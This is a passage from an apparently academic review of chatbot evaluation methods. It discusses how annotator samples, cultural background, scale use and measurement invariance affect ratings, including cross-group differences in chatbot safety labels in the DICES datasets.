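The two sides often defend different claims. In a chatbot study, the claim might be that some effect can occur, that chatbot A beats chatbot B among people like the annotators, or that it does so among users. PolMeth's *Offering (constructive) criticism when reviewing (experimental) research* advises reviewers to judge a sample against the study's goals and hypotheses, not as good or bad in itself. By that test, the same ten students could be enough for one of these claims and useless for another.

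### "The effect can occur"

Suppose a researcher theorises that people trust a chatbot more when it admits to being unsure. Sherman argues that if such a theory is correct, its prediction should hold for whoever is in the study, so a convenience sample can test it. Biologists reason in the same way when they study cells in genetically identical mice. They want as little random variation as possible so that an effect is easy to see, and they do not claim that their animals represent all mice.

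Some studies aim only to show that a behaviour is possible, which Sherman calls an existence proof. If twenty students trust the hesitant chatbot more in a sound experiment, the effect exists, and older participants are not needed to establish that.

Sherman illustrates the limits of such a conclusion with an experiment on stereotypes. Participants who count backwards by thirteens while forming an impression of a stranger rely on stereotypes more than participants who do not count. Concluding that people exactly like these stereotype more when doing exactly this task would be accurate but dull, while concluding that people everywhere stereotype more whenever they are mentally busy would be an overstatement. Sherman prefers to conclude that the data are consistent with the theory, but admits to having often written the broader version because it reads more naturally.

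Narrow studies can also help predict how other groups will behave if they identify the cause of an effect. Sherman cites a 1981 experiment in which Chaiken and Baldwin led University of Toronto students to behave either more or less like environmentalists. Students with weak opinions on the subject then changed their opinions to match their behaviour, while those with firm opinions did not. Researchers could therefore predict a larger effect in any group whose opinions tend to be weak, even one they had never tested. Similarly, if only people who know little about a topic trust the hesitant chatbot more, a developer could predict how doctors and patients will react to medical answers.

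This defence is convincing for existence proofs, but weaker for theories about people in general. If the students behave as predicted, the experiment cannot show whether the theory is right generally or only about students. Sherman's own laboratory illustrates the risk. About 20 years ago, at Northwestern University, its pool of student participants was roughly 67 per cent white. Its current pool, at the University of California, Davis, is about 60 per cent Asian. The laboratory's researchers never worried about this shift, and Sherman concedes that they may have missed some group differences.

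Sherman would not require authors to describe their sample when it is irrelevant to the theory. But Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025) argue in *Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology* that authors should say how far their findings generalise even when generalising was not the aim, because other people need to interpret and apply them. That seems especially important for chatbots, since a developer may turn a result about trust into a design decision within weeks.

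### "A beats B here"

If researchers claim only that students at their university prefer A, a sample of those students is the right one. Jager, Putnick and Bornstein argued in 2017 that homogeneous convenience samples, which are not drawn at random, can even have an advantage over mixed ones. They reasoned that a study recruiting whoever responds will usually contain the wrong proportions of each group, so it may be unclear whom the average describes. If everyone in the study has the same level of education, the proportions can't be wrong for education, and the result applies to a population the researchers can name.

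Jager, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability of Developmental Research Through Increased Use of Homogeneous Convenience Samples*, tested this argument by simulating biased recruitment by ethnicity and socioeconomic status in studies of how well adolescents do at school. Homogeneous convenience samples reliably gave less biased estimates than mixed ones, especially when participants were alike in several respects. The improvement was smaller for associations, such as correlations, than for averages. A preference for one chatbot over another is more like an association, since it links the chatbot to the score, so homogeneous groups may help less with comparing chatbots than with scoring one.

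The worked example shows that this advantage holds only if researchers narrow their conclusion along with their sample. Suppose a mixed convenience sample has 80 annotators from group 1 and 20 from group 2, although each group makes up half of all users. Its average preference will be about 0.30, which is correct for neither group 1 (0.40) nor all users (0.15). A sample entirely from group 1 gives the right answer for group 1, but as an estimate for all users it is off by 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the mixed sample. The calculation also favours the mixed sample by assuming that its 20 people from group 2 are typical of their group, which people who are easy to recruit often are not.

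Jager and colleagues still regard random samples of the whole population as the surest solution, where feasible. Matching annotators on age and education does not make them typical of that group. For example, graduates who sign up to a recruitment platform may like chatbots more or less than other graduates do.

Even a claim limited to the place where a study was run can be too broad. In animal experiments, researchers often reduce variation by using inbred animals of one sex, kept in identical cages. Karp and Fry (2021), in *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?*, consider a study of a drug's effect on the liver that uses male Wistar rats in a highly standardised environment. The study's "inference space", their term for the population to which its results apply, is male Wistar rats in that environment, not rats in general.

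Researchers once hoped that stricter standardisation would at least let other laboratories reproduce their results. Crabbe and colleagues tested this with several strains of mice in three North American laboratories. *Can animal data predict human outcome?* recounts that they had the mice shipped on the same day from the same supplier, and that all experimenters wore the same kind of gloves. The mice still behaved differently from one laboratory to another, and small genetic effects were especially sensitive to the surroundings.

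The more tightly a laboratory controls its conditions, the more its results may depend on details peculiar to that laboratory. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* credits Würbel with the term "standardization fallacy" for the assumption that a more precise result in one laboratory is more likely to hold in others.

Annotator training may have a similar effect. The three Swedish researchers who rated older adults' enjoyment of a robot spent four hours agreeing on what enjoyment looks like. Another three might have reached a different understanding. Agreement within one team cannot rule this out, so it may be safest to assume that the shared understanding belongs to this team, rather than to Swedish speakers with PhD training.

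### "A beats B for users"

Most developers want to make claims about users, which Sherman's defence does not cover. Sherman agrees that when research aims to develop or test something for practical use, the sample must represent the people who will use it. A chatbot evaluation that guides a release is this kind of research, even if it is done at a university using the methods of psychology.

A new rating scale raises the same issue, because other researchers will use it on other people. *Scale development*, a review of how researchers build questionnaires, found that homogeneous and convenience samples were a recurring limitation. In one study it covered, the researchers had surveyed only American consumers and warned that their results might not apply in other cultures. The review recommends testing a new scale on varied, random samples.

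The work of Henrich and colleagues makes it risky to assume that the interaction is zero, but does not show how large it is for chatbots. Adding a second country is not always enough. *Generalizability is not optional* points out that samples of online users, or of highly educated students outside the West, create similar problems to WEIRD samples. For example, a study of graduates in Boston and Bangalore would provide no evidence about people who left school at 16.

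Some evidence suggests that narrow samples often give the right answer anyway. LSE Government's *What can social scientists learn from convenience samples?* (2016) describes 20 experiments run on both national and convenience samples. In 16 of them, the effects in the two samples were statistically indistinguishable. This suggests that interactions are often small, at least between a convenience sample and the country as a whole.

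But two effects can differ by a lot even when a test finds no significant difference between them. In the worked example, the true preference is 0.40 in a study of 100 people from group 1 and 0.15 in a study of 100 users chosen evenly from both groups. A standard test would miss this difference about 58 per cent of the time. A national sample also covers only one country, so the 16 matches are weak evidence about users elsewhere.

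The statistician R. A. Fisher made the classic argument for varied samples in *The Design of Experiments* (1935). He argued that a conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" when it holds while other conditions vary than when the experimenter keeps them constant. Piepho describes how Fisher applied this idea to trials on several farms. If researchers want to predict results on new farms from the same population, the relevant error is how much a treatment's effect varies between farms. Precision then depends mainly on the number of farms rather than on how carefully the researchers measure each one.

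The same holds for annotators. Suppose that a chatbot has users in many equally large groups, and that preferences for A over B vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.25. If researchers choose m groups at random and recruit n annotators in total, the variance of their estimate is

0.25² / m + 1² / n.

With 100 annotators from one group, the typical error is about 0.27. With 1,000 annotators from one group it is still 0.25, because the extra people reduce only the second term. With 100 annotators, ten from each of ten groups, it falls to about 0.13, so they are far more informative about users than 1,000 people from one group. This advantage depends on choosing the groups at random, which researchers rarely do. Sherman notes that cross-cultural psychology has mostly compared North America and Western Europe with East Asia, partly because some cultures are easier to reach than others.

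In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni shows that a statistical analysis can produce intervals that are too narrow when it omits a source of variation. Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments using the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and are slower when the word names a different colour. Each experiment had 20 participants, with 200 trials per participant. When the analysis ignored which participant had produced each trial, each experiment's interval was so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside it. When the analysis allowed for differences between people, the intervals widened to an appropriate size.

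Psychologists now routinely make this allowance for participants. The published version of *The generalizability crisis* (2020) says that few do the same for the tasks, materials and research sites they also want to generalise over. If 20 annotators give 4,000 ratings of a chatbot, the sample of annotators is still only 20, and if all 20 come from one university, the ratings provide evidence about only that university.

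*Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) calls the effect found in a single setting a "simple effect"; varying the setting brings researchers closer to the "main effect". In the worked example, 0.40 is a simple effect and 0.15 is the main effect. A paper that reports 0.40 and concludes that "users prefer A" has presented a simple effect as the main effect.

Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, define external validity as the probability that two independent studies of the same size produce results within a chosen distance of each other. To apply this definition, researchers must decide which conditions stay fixed and which vary between studies. They must also decide which similarities between the results matter, such as whether the same system comes first or the whole ranking is the same.

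That first decision can change the answer. Suppose two teams each recruit 100 annotators, and "similar" means naming the same winner. If both teams recruit from group 1, they will almost certainly agree that A is better. If each team tosses a coin to choose between group 1 and group 2, they will agree only about 51 per cent of the time. Larger samples would not help, because each team would only become more certain about its own group. A successful replication at the same university is therefore weak evidence about users in general.

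Animal researchers have tested whether deliberately varying conditions within each laboratory, rather than keeping them narrow, makes results more reproducible. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011) compared two strains of mice in six laboratories, using 384 animals and five behavioural tests. In each laboratory, half the mice were 12 weeks old and had the same nesting material. The other half were either 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or something to climb on. Results from the varied mice tended to be more consistent across laboratories, but the improvement was too small to overcome the large differences between laboratories.

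Later attempts also had mixed success. *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* reports a benefit from testing animals at different times. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* reports no such benefit from mixing mice from different facilities, which had seemed promising because such mice differ in many ways, including behaviour.

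Varying the annotators probably helps only if they differ in traits that affect the result. A researcher who adds mature students to a sample of undergraduates has varied age, but everyone still attends the same university and may share a sense of humour. If the younger students prefer chatbot A because of its jokes, the older students may prefer it too, in which case the bias will hardly change. To choose a better second group, the researcher would need to know which traits make people like the jokes.

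## How an annotator's background enters a judgement

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have failed an exam, and it replies, "Rough one! You'll smash the resit." An annotator then rates, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the chatbot was warm. To do so, they need to understand the reply, compare it with how people ought to respond to bad news, decide whether friendliness from a machine counts, work out what the question means by "warm", and pick a number. Their background can affect every step, and researchers who see only a low score cannot tell which steps led to it.

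### Understanding the reply

An American annotator may not know that a resit is a second attempt at an exam, yet would pass any screening for native English. Dialects create the same problem within one country. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect widespread among African Americans. They took 100 written conversations with figures such as doctors and teachers, and had three language models rewrite those figures' lines in light, medium and heavy dialect. A student stuck on maths is asked "What part you strugglin' with?" in one light version and "Where it messin' you up at?" in the heavy one. The researchers prompted the models to make the heavy version hard for outsiders to follow. To learn how AAVE speakers would react to such chatbots, they recruited 12 university students who speak the dialect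 in daily life.

These students rated standard American English highest for warmth, trustworthiness, ease of communication and suitability for the role, and scores generally fell as the dialect grew heavier. The heavy versions also preserved the original meaning less well, and annotators commented that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt had asked for a middle-aged woman. The students may therefore have marked down a poor imitation as well as the dialect itself.

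Agreement among the students was low, between 0.11 and 0.36 depending on the quality being rated. Those who had liked the idea of an AAVE-speaking chatbot before seeing one gave noticeably different ratings from those who had not. Knowing the dialect equipped the students to judge the replies but did not determine their opinions. Nobody unfamiliar with AAVE rated the same conversations, so the study can't show how much failing to understand the dialect changes a score.

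### What counts as a fitting reply

Annotators who understand every word can still disagree about how people should behave. For *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked four professors who study culture for situations in which the ideal reply differs between cultures, such as accepting food or giving criticism. They combined six situations with eight relationships, such as boss and employee, to get 48 conversations. For each, a language model wrote an opening line and five replies with the same content in different styles. In one conversation, a friend asks what changed after a failed exam. The speaker boasts of a "superior study routine" in the proud reply and treats the failure as a reminder to work harder in the humble one.

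Twenty-four annotators from the United States, India, China, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Mexico and Nigeria chose the reply that best fitted their own norms. Dutch annotators favoured directness and Japanese annotators favoured politeness, as earlier research would predict. Nigerian annotators expected people to insist when offering food or gifts. Indian annotators expected more gratitude at work than within families. The researchers think a sense of duty makes thanks less necessary between relatives. An Indian annotator might therefore welcome repeated thanks from a chatbot acting as a colleague but find them odd from one acting as a companion.

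With three annotators per country, one unusual person is a third of that country's sample, so these results are better as illustrations than as estimates. The conversations were also all in English and between people, and annotators may not expect the same manners from a chatbot.

Havaldar and colleagues then asked five language models to choose the most appropriate reply for each country. The models' choices fell within the annotators' accepted range in 64 per cent of conversations for the United States and 49 per cent for India. If models also write in a style that suits Americans, American annotators will score them well for a reason that does not apply in India. But the percentages partly reflect how much each country's three annotators disagreed, because disagreement widens the accepted range. If they choose three neighbouring replies, all three count as correct, and a random guess succeeds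 60 per cent of the time.

### What people expect of a machine

Whether an annotator finds a chatbot's sympathy kind or fake may depend on whether they think of the chatbot as a companion or a tool. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) describes two studies in which Folk, Wu and Heine asked people how much they would enjoy a conversation with a chatbot and how they would feel about someone else bonding with one. In the first study, of 675 students in Canada, those of East Asian descent were less uncomfortable with other people bonding with chatbots than those of European descent. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy a conversation more than the Canadian-born did. In the second study, of 984 adults, Chinese and Japanese participants were more positive than Americans.

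Folk and colleagues attribute much of this difference to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things. Chinese participants anthropomorphised technology most, followed by Japanese and then American participants. The researchers connect this with religious traditions in which objects can have spirits. East Asians' greater exposure to social chatbots could also contribute, but it did not fully explain the difference. Participants only imagined a conversation, so the results concern the attitudes people bring to a chatbot rather than how they judge one they have used.

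In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes, in their own language and about everyday subjects such as food. Participants then rated it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers formed these two clusters after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast. The clusters do not match a simple division between East and West, because Japan and South Korea were grouped with the United States and Germany. The study did not include China because the model was unavailable there.

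In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers compared a chatbot that had a human name, a human emoji, an informal style and varying response speeds with one that had a robot emoji and a neutral style. Some versions were also warmer and asked more friendly questions. Humanlike design made Brazilians more trusting and keener to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the human name and style without the extra warmth made people less trusting and less keen to use it again. These findings are tentative because each version had about 100 people per country and the researchers had not planned to test these particular differences. If they hold, there is a system-by-group interaction, in which a Brazilian group and a Japanese group would tend to choose different chatbots.

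Expectations also vary within a country. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) asked people to describe their ideal AI. European Americans put more weight on controlling it and preferred it to have no emotions, while Chinese respondents cared more about feeling connected to it. African Americans' answers shared features of both. Recruiting only Americans therefore does not control for differences in what annotators expect of AI.

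### What the question means

Translating a question makes it easier to see differences in how people read it. In *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces*, Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues (2024) translated an English questionnaire about voice assistants into German and Japanese. Users rate an assistant on seven-point scales between opposites, such as "flexible" and "inflexible". The English version has separate items for trust and reliance, but Japanese speakers often use the corresponding words interchangeably. Seven bilingual speakers identified this problem in a pilot, so they and the researchers listed synonyms and tested new word pairs with six more people.

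One part of the questionnaire still worked poorly. Three of its items are supposed to measure how flexibly the assistant communicates, so answers to them should rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.25 among 198 Japanese users. It was also low among 185 German users (0.44) and in earlier English data (0.47). It would be risky to attribute the lower Japanese figure to culture, because the Japanese and German users also differed in age and preferred assistant. About 72 per cent of the Germans were under 35, against 12 per cent of the Japanese, and Google Assistant was the favourite of 58 per cent of the Japanese but 30 per cent of the Germans.

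A translator's choice of a single word can also change what people are rating. When Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) translated "The system sympathized with me" into Chinese for *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, they rejected one obvious word for sympathy because it often implies pity. With that word, Chinese annotators would in effect have been rating whether the system pitied them.

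### Choosing a number

Response styles are habits in using a scale that have little to do with what is being rated. Some people favour the ends of the scale, some prefer the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement. People may also judge by local standards. Someone used to very formal service might give a polite chatbot a 3 where another person gives it a 5, although both noticed the same politeness.

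Schmidmaier and colleagues found a large difference between two groups of participants that might be due to response style. Each of the 400 participants watched one of four videos, two showing empathic companions and two showing plain apps, and rated ten statements on sliders from 0 to 100. Half were native Chinese speakers in mainland China, and the other half took the English version and mostly lived in the European Economic Area. The two groups rated the companions similarly, but the Chinese group rated the plain apps much higher than the English group did, with medians for emotional responsiveness up to 52 points higher.

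The researchers cite earlier work in which Chinese respondents gave fewer extreme rejections than British ones but just as many extreme approvals. This could raise low ratings without changing high ones. But on a scale from 0 to 100, a median 52 points higher than another must be at least 52, which is past the midpoint, and avoiding the bottom of the scale would not by itself raise ratings that far. Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that cultures may also differ in how they interpret an absence of empathy, or that the groups differed because they came from different recruitment companies. All ten statements were favourable, so a habit of agreeing should have raised the companions' ratings too, which makes it a less natural explanation.

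Evidence about a service robot also suggests that response style does not fully explain differences in ratings between cultures. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated the robot as warmer and more humanlike than American participants did, but not significantly more competent. A general preference for higher numbers should have raised their competence scores as well.

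Response styles matter even to researchers who only want to compare chatbots, because a habit of avoiding the bottom of the scale, unlike a group effect, does not cancel out of the comparison. Suppose one group rates a good chatbot at 80 and a bad one at 20, while another group with the same opinions rates them at 80 and 50. The gap between the chatbots is 60 points in the first group but 30 in the second. Pairwise comparisons avoid this particular problem.

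### Same opinion, different means

Researchers check for these differences by testing measurement invariance, the property that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The usual model, set out in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × opinion + noise.

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the intercept as the answer expected from someone whose underlying opinion is average. The loading is how far the answer moves when the opinion changes by one unit.

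Suppose everyone in two countries agrees that chatbot A deserves 1.0 for warmth and chatbot B deserves 0.4, on a scale where 0 is average. In country 1, the intercept is 3.2 and the loading is 0.5, so A's mean rating is 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.70. The table compares this with two possibilities for country 2.

| | Country 1 | Country 2, intercept 2.8 | Country 2, intercept 2.8 and loading 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
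| Chatbot A | 3.70 | 3.30 | 3.05 |
| Chatbot B | 3.40 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| A minus B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Annotators in both countries hold identical opinions of the two chatbots. A different intercept makes country 2's annotators look less impressed by both chatbots, which a researcher could mistake for a group effect. A different loading makes their preference for A look half as strong, which a researcher could mistake for a system-by-group interaction.

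There are three usual levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural invariance** means that the same questions belong together in every group. Without it, researchers cannot compare scores at all.
- **Metric invariance** means that the loadings are also equal. *Stigma of Mental Illness in Germans and Turkish Immigrants in Germany* explains that researchers can then compare correlations between groups. They can also compare the gap between two chatbots.
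- **Scalar invariance** means that the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare average scores.

To test these levels, researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group. They then force the loadings to be equal, followed by the intercepts, and check how much worse the model fits. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit. By a widely used rule, invariance fails if the index drops by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. The Chinese and English empathy scales passed, with drops of 0.003 and 0.007.

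Other scales often pass the metric test and fail the scalar one. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) reports this for a scale in English, German and Italian, and *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* reports it for Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a one-factor scale of support for military AI also failed the scalar test across nine countries, with a drop of 0.015. In these studies, researchers could compare relationships between answers across groups, but differences in average scores might come from the questions.

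Groups can still be compared when a few intercepts differ. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) tested a questionnaire on people who do small paid tasks online, whom many annotation studies recruit. Five questions needed different intercepts in different countries, but the researchers could still compare countries' averages because at least two questions for each motivation had equal intercepts.

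However, passing the scalar test does not rule out every response style. If a habit raises each intercept by 0.2 times that question's loading, the answers are the same as if everyone's opinion had risen by 0.2. The test detects questions whose answers are out of line with the rest, and here there are none. So the empathy scale could pass even though response style might still explain a 52-point gap. Some researchers therefore add anchoring vignettes, fixed descriptions that every group rates, to see how each group uses the scale. This helps only if the groups understand the descriptions in the same way.

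### An easy test in Britain and America

The largest comparison of this kind for chatbots comes from HUMAINE, a continuing evaluation by the recruitment company Prolific. Participants talk to two anonymous models and compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and ethics, then name an overall winner. In the United Kingdom and the United States, 23,707 people had taken part by June 2026. *The State of HUMAINE* reports that factor loadings differed by less than 0.04 between the two countries, between people aged 18 to 34 and those over 55, and between ethnic groups. Prolific concludes that these groups do not use the questions differently.

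This is good evidence of metric invariance among British and American participants, but comparing two English-speaking countries is an easy test. The word "trust" needed no translation, and the countries share much of their media and many conversational habits. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) likewise found scalar invariance for a media literacy scale in the United States and Singapore, where English is an official language. The HUMAINE result doesn't show whether its questions would work in Japanese, and equal loadings do not establish equal intercepts.

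The loadings may also be similar because one overall impression influences every answer. A single factor explains 65 per cent of the variation in HUMAINE's five answers, which Prolific interprets as this kind of halo effect. If people choose a favourite and then mostly repeat that choice, the loadings will look alike in every group, even if the groups mean different things by "trust". Groups can also use the questions in the same way but have different preferences, and some models rank several places higher in one country than in the other.

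HUMAINE also suggests that background is easy to overrate. Prolific compared each person's four specific answers with their overall choice, checking, for example, whether they preferred a chatbot they trusted less than the other. People who made one kind of judgement were markedly more likely to make it again, but age, country, education and ethnicity were almost unrelated to which kinds people made.

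### Why begin with one group

The strongest reason to begin a validation study with one group is invariance, which means that everyone reads the questions and uses the scale in roughly the same way. With invariance, researchers can attribute a gap between two chatbots to opinions instead of to a change in what the questions measure. Pooling two groups too early can hide differences in how they read the questions or use the scale. If researchers combined equal numbers from country 1 and the lower-loading version of country 2, they would find a gap of 0.225, which is wrong for both countries.

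Starting with one group also lets researchers fix a bad scale before paying to translate it. The voice-assistant questions about flexibility had poor internal consistency even in English, so improving them first might have saved work on the German and Japanese versions.

But researchers cannot test invariance with one group, because the test compares loadings and intercepts between two groups. Adding annotators from country 1 provides no evidence about whether country 2's intercept is 3.2 or 2.8.

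The second group also has to be fairly large. Schmidmaier and colleagues used 200 people per language, and Seaborn and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 250 for their version of the analysis. Three trained annotators per country, however expert, are far too few. Researchers also need several questions about each quality, since with only one they cannot separate a different intercept from a different opinion. Anyone who hopes to add a second country later should therefore ask the first group several questions about a quality such as warmth, not just "Was the chatbot warm?"

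## Safety ratings compared across groups

When different groups label the same chatbot conversations for safety, differences between their labels cannot come from the conversations. Most such studies find that groups differ. But people within a group often disagree too, so working out how much annotators' backgrounds contribute takes some care.

### India and the United States

Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected labels for 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. In each of two phases, four months apart, they used 96 annotators from India and the United States and assigned 40 to each conversation. Annotators answered "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure" to 24 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, on subjects such as harmful content and unfair bias. The results below come from the second phase, which had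 52 annotators in India and 44 in the United States.

The researchers measured disagreement with the Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two lists differ. They turned each annotator's answers about a conversation into a list of 72 ones and zeros, three for each question, with a one marking the chosen answer. If two annotators differ on only one question, their lists differ in two places, and the distance is 2/72, or about 0.028.

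The average distance between two American annotators was 0.030, or a difference on about one question in 24, compared with 0.064, or just over two questions, between two Indian annotators. American men from one recruitment pool were the most uniform group, at 0.018. Indian men from the other pool were the most varied, at 0.123, but that pool had only 12 Indian annotators in total, so a few unusual people could have produced the figure. The same few people may also explain much of the overall gap between men (0.060) and women (0.037), because American men and women were almost equally uniform.

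A small distance can be misleading, because two annotators who rate every reply "safe" have a distance of zero whether they considered each reply carefully or missed every problem. The distances measure how much ratings varied within each country, not which country was stricter.

For about a quarter of the conversations, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes were close, with 15 to 25 on each side. A typical study with three annotators could easily miss this disagreement. If 40 people split 20–20 and a researcher picks three of them at random, all three will agree about 23 per cent of the time. If they split 25–15, the majority of the three will contradict the majority of the 40 about 31 per cent of the time.

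Nineteen annotators took part in both phases, and eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. One did so 3,199 times. Annotators gave about 10,000 answers per phase on average, so ten contradictions could be slips, but the annotator with 3,199 was probably guessing, had come to understand the questions differently, or had really changed their mind.

Aroyo and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the recruitment pool mattered. In the abstract they report significant differences between annotation platforms, but in the results section they say the differences between the two pools were not statistically significant. Annotators from the smaller pool varied more in both countries, which suggests a difference, but 24 people were too few to establish it. Indian annotators varied more than US annotators in both pools, so the contrast between the countries does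 not depend on the pool.

### Varying country or holding it constant

The same project produced DICES, a public collection of safety labels with details of who gave each one. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts, both of which use conversations where people deliberately tried to provoke unsafe replies from the chatbot.

DICES-990 has annotators from India and the United States. Their number, 173, matches the total for the two phases above when the 19 returning people are counted once (96 + 96 − 19), so it is not a second, independent comparison of the two countries. DICES-350 has 350 different conversations and uses only annotators in the United States, so that researchers can compare age, gender and ethnicity without differences between countries affecting the results. The plan was to recruit about 120 people, divided equally among twelve combinations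 of three age groups and four ethnic groups.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Annotators recruited | 173 (93 in India, 80 in the US) | 123, all in the US |
| Annotators flagged for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Labels per conversation | 60–70 | 104 after exclusions |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Twelve groups of ten people in one country required about 120 annotators, and the same design in India and the United States would have needed twice as many. Aroyo and colleagues say they limited the number of traits to save recruitment time, simplify the analysis and gain statistical power. Holding country constant also limits the number of traits, but it leaves open whether, for example, the effect of age in the United States would also appear in India.

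The final DICES-350 group had 57 women and 47 men. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. These groups are large for an annotation study but small for comparing populations. The age balance was less even than planned, with nearly twice as many Gen Z annotators as there were in each of the two older groups.

Every DICES-350 conversation also has a label from a specialist in online safety, checked by five others. This expert label differed from the annotators' majority in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4 per cent it was the reverse. Switching from the majority's labels to the expert's would therefore raise the share of these conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points.

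The comparison cannot show whether the experts or the other annotators were right. The experts may have recognised dangers that other people missed. But they also write the guidelines for safety evaluations, so they may have been applying company policy, while the other annotators judged what would bother them or people they know.

Which ethnic group's annotators agreed most with each other depends on the measure. Latine annotators agreed significantly more than other groups on a standard reliability score, but White annotators agreed most when agreement was measured as the share of people choosing the most popular answer. The second measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it favours groups that mostly answer "safe".

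### Which annotators said "unsafe"

In one DICES-350 conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies "Great! I will be here when you return!" Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70 per cent of the 23 Black annotators called this unsafe, against 36 per cent of the 25 White annotators. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. A majority of three randomly chosen Black annotators from this group would call the conversation unsafe about 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 29 per cent for three randomly chosen White annotators.

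A single striking conversation may be unrepresentative, so Homan and colleagues analysed all 1,340 conversations from both parts of DICES, with 252 annotators and about 101,000 overall judgements. They treated "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as three steps on one scale and modelled each judgement roughly as

tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + conversation + annotator + ethnicity + gender + age + education + phase.

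"Phase" is the round of data collection. The conversation and annotator terms allow for some conversations being worse than others and some annotators being stricter than others, and partial pooling keeps these estimates from becoming extreme when there are few ratings. In the table of main results, a ratio above 1 means a stronger tendency towards "unsafe", and each interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model is right. Homan and colleagues call these figures odds ratios, but the model they describe is a probit, which does not yield exact odds ratios, so the sizes are best treated as approximate.

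| Trait | Compared with | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | 3.08 | 2.17–4.39 |
| Indigenous | White | 2.27 | 1.24–4.23 |
| Latine | White | 1.28 | 0.89–1.86 |
| Black | White | 1.14 | 0.78–1.70 |
| East Asian | White | 0.53 | 0.36–0.77 |
| Women | Men | 1.25 | 0.98–1.59 |
| Older age group | Younger | 0.67 | 0.61–0.74 |
| High school or less | College | 1.31 | 0.95–1.78 |

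Younger annotators rated conversations unsafe more often. The paper's table, a graph and the discussion section support this, though one passage contradicts it. An exception was the lynching-tree conversation, which 67 per cent of the oldest group and 55 per cent of the youngest rated unsafe. Black and White annotators did not differ clearly overall, despite the large gap between them on that conversation. An average over many conversations can hide a strong difference on the few that concern a particular group.

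The South Asian figure is the largest, but it may partly reflect where annotators lived as well as their ethnicity. The model has no term for country, and many of the 46 South Asian annotators were presumably in India. Someone in Delhi and someone of Indian descent in Chicago would both count as South Asian.

Homan and colleagues also tested whether traits have different effects in combination, which is what they mean by "intersectionality". In this more complex model, the combination of being East Asian and a woman has a ratio of 0.47 (interval 0.23 to 0.93), which is multiplied by the separate ratios for ethnicity and gender. The ratio for East Asian women compared with White men is therefore 0.87 × 1.27 × 0.47 ≈ 0.52.

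The estimates for two other combinations the paper emphasises are much less certain. For South Asian women, the extra factor is 1.56, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.83. For Indigenous annotators without a college education, it is 2.64, with an interval from 0.65 to 15.43. Both intervals include 1, the value for no extra effect. Only ten annotators were Indigenous, and some of them had been to college.

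There is better evidence that Indigenous annotators reacted more strongly to severe content. Experts had graded about half the conversations from "benign" to "extreme". The estimated chance that an Indigenous woman would call a conversation "unsafe" rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for a White woman. The interval for this difference (1.03 to 1.53) narrowly excludes 1, and the estimate is based on the same ten people.

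The paper's statement that safety ratings do not clearly vary by ethnicity alone seems to contradict the table. It comes from the more complex model, where the South Asian figure falls to 1.27. That figure describes only men judging conversations from the first phase, because separate terms cover women and the later phases, so it does not mean that South Asian annotators as a whole resembled White ones.

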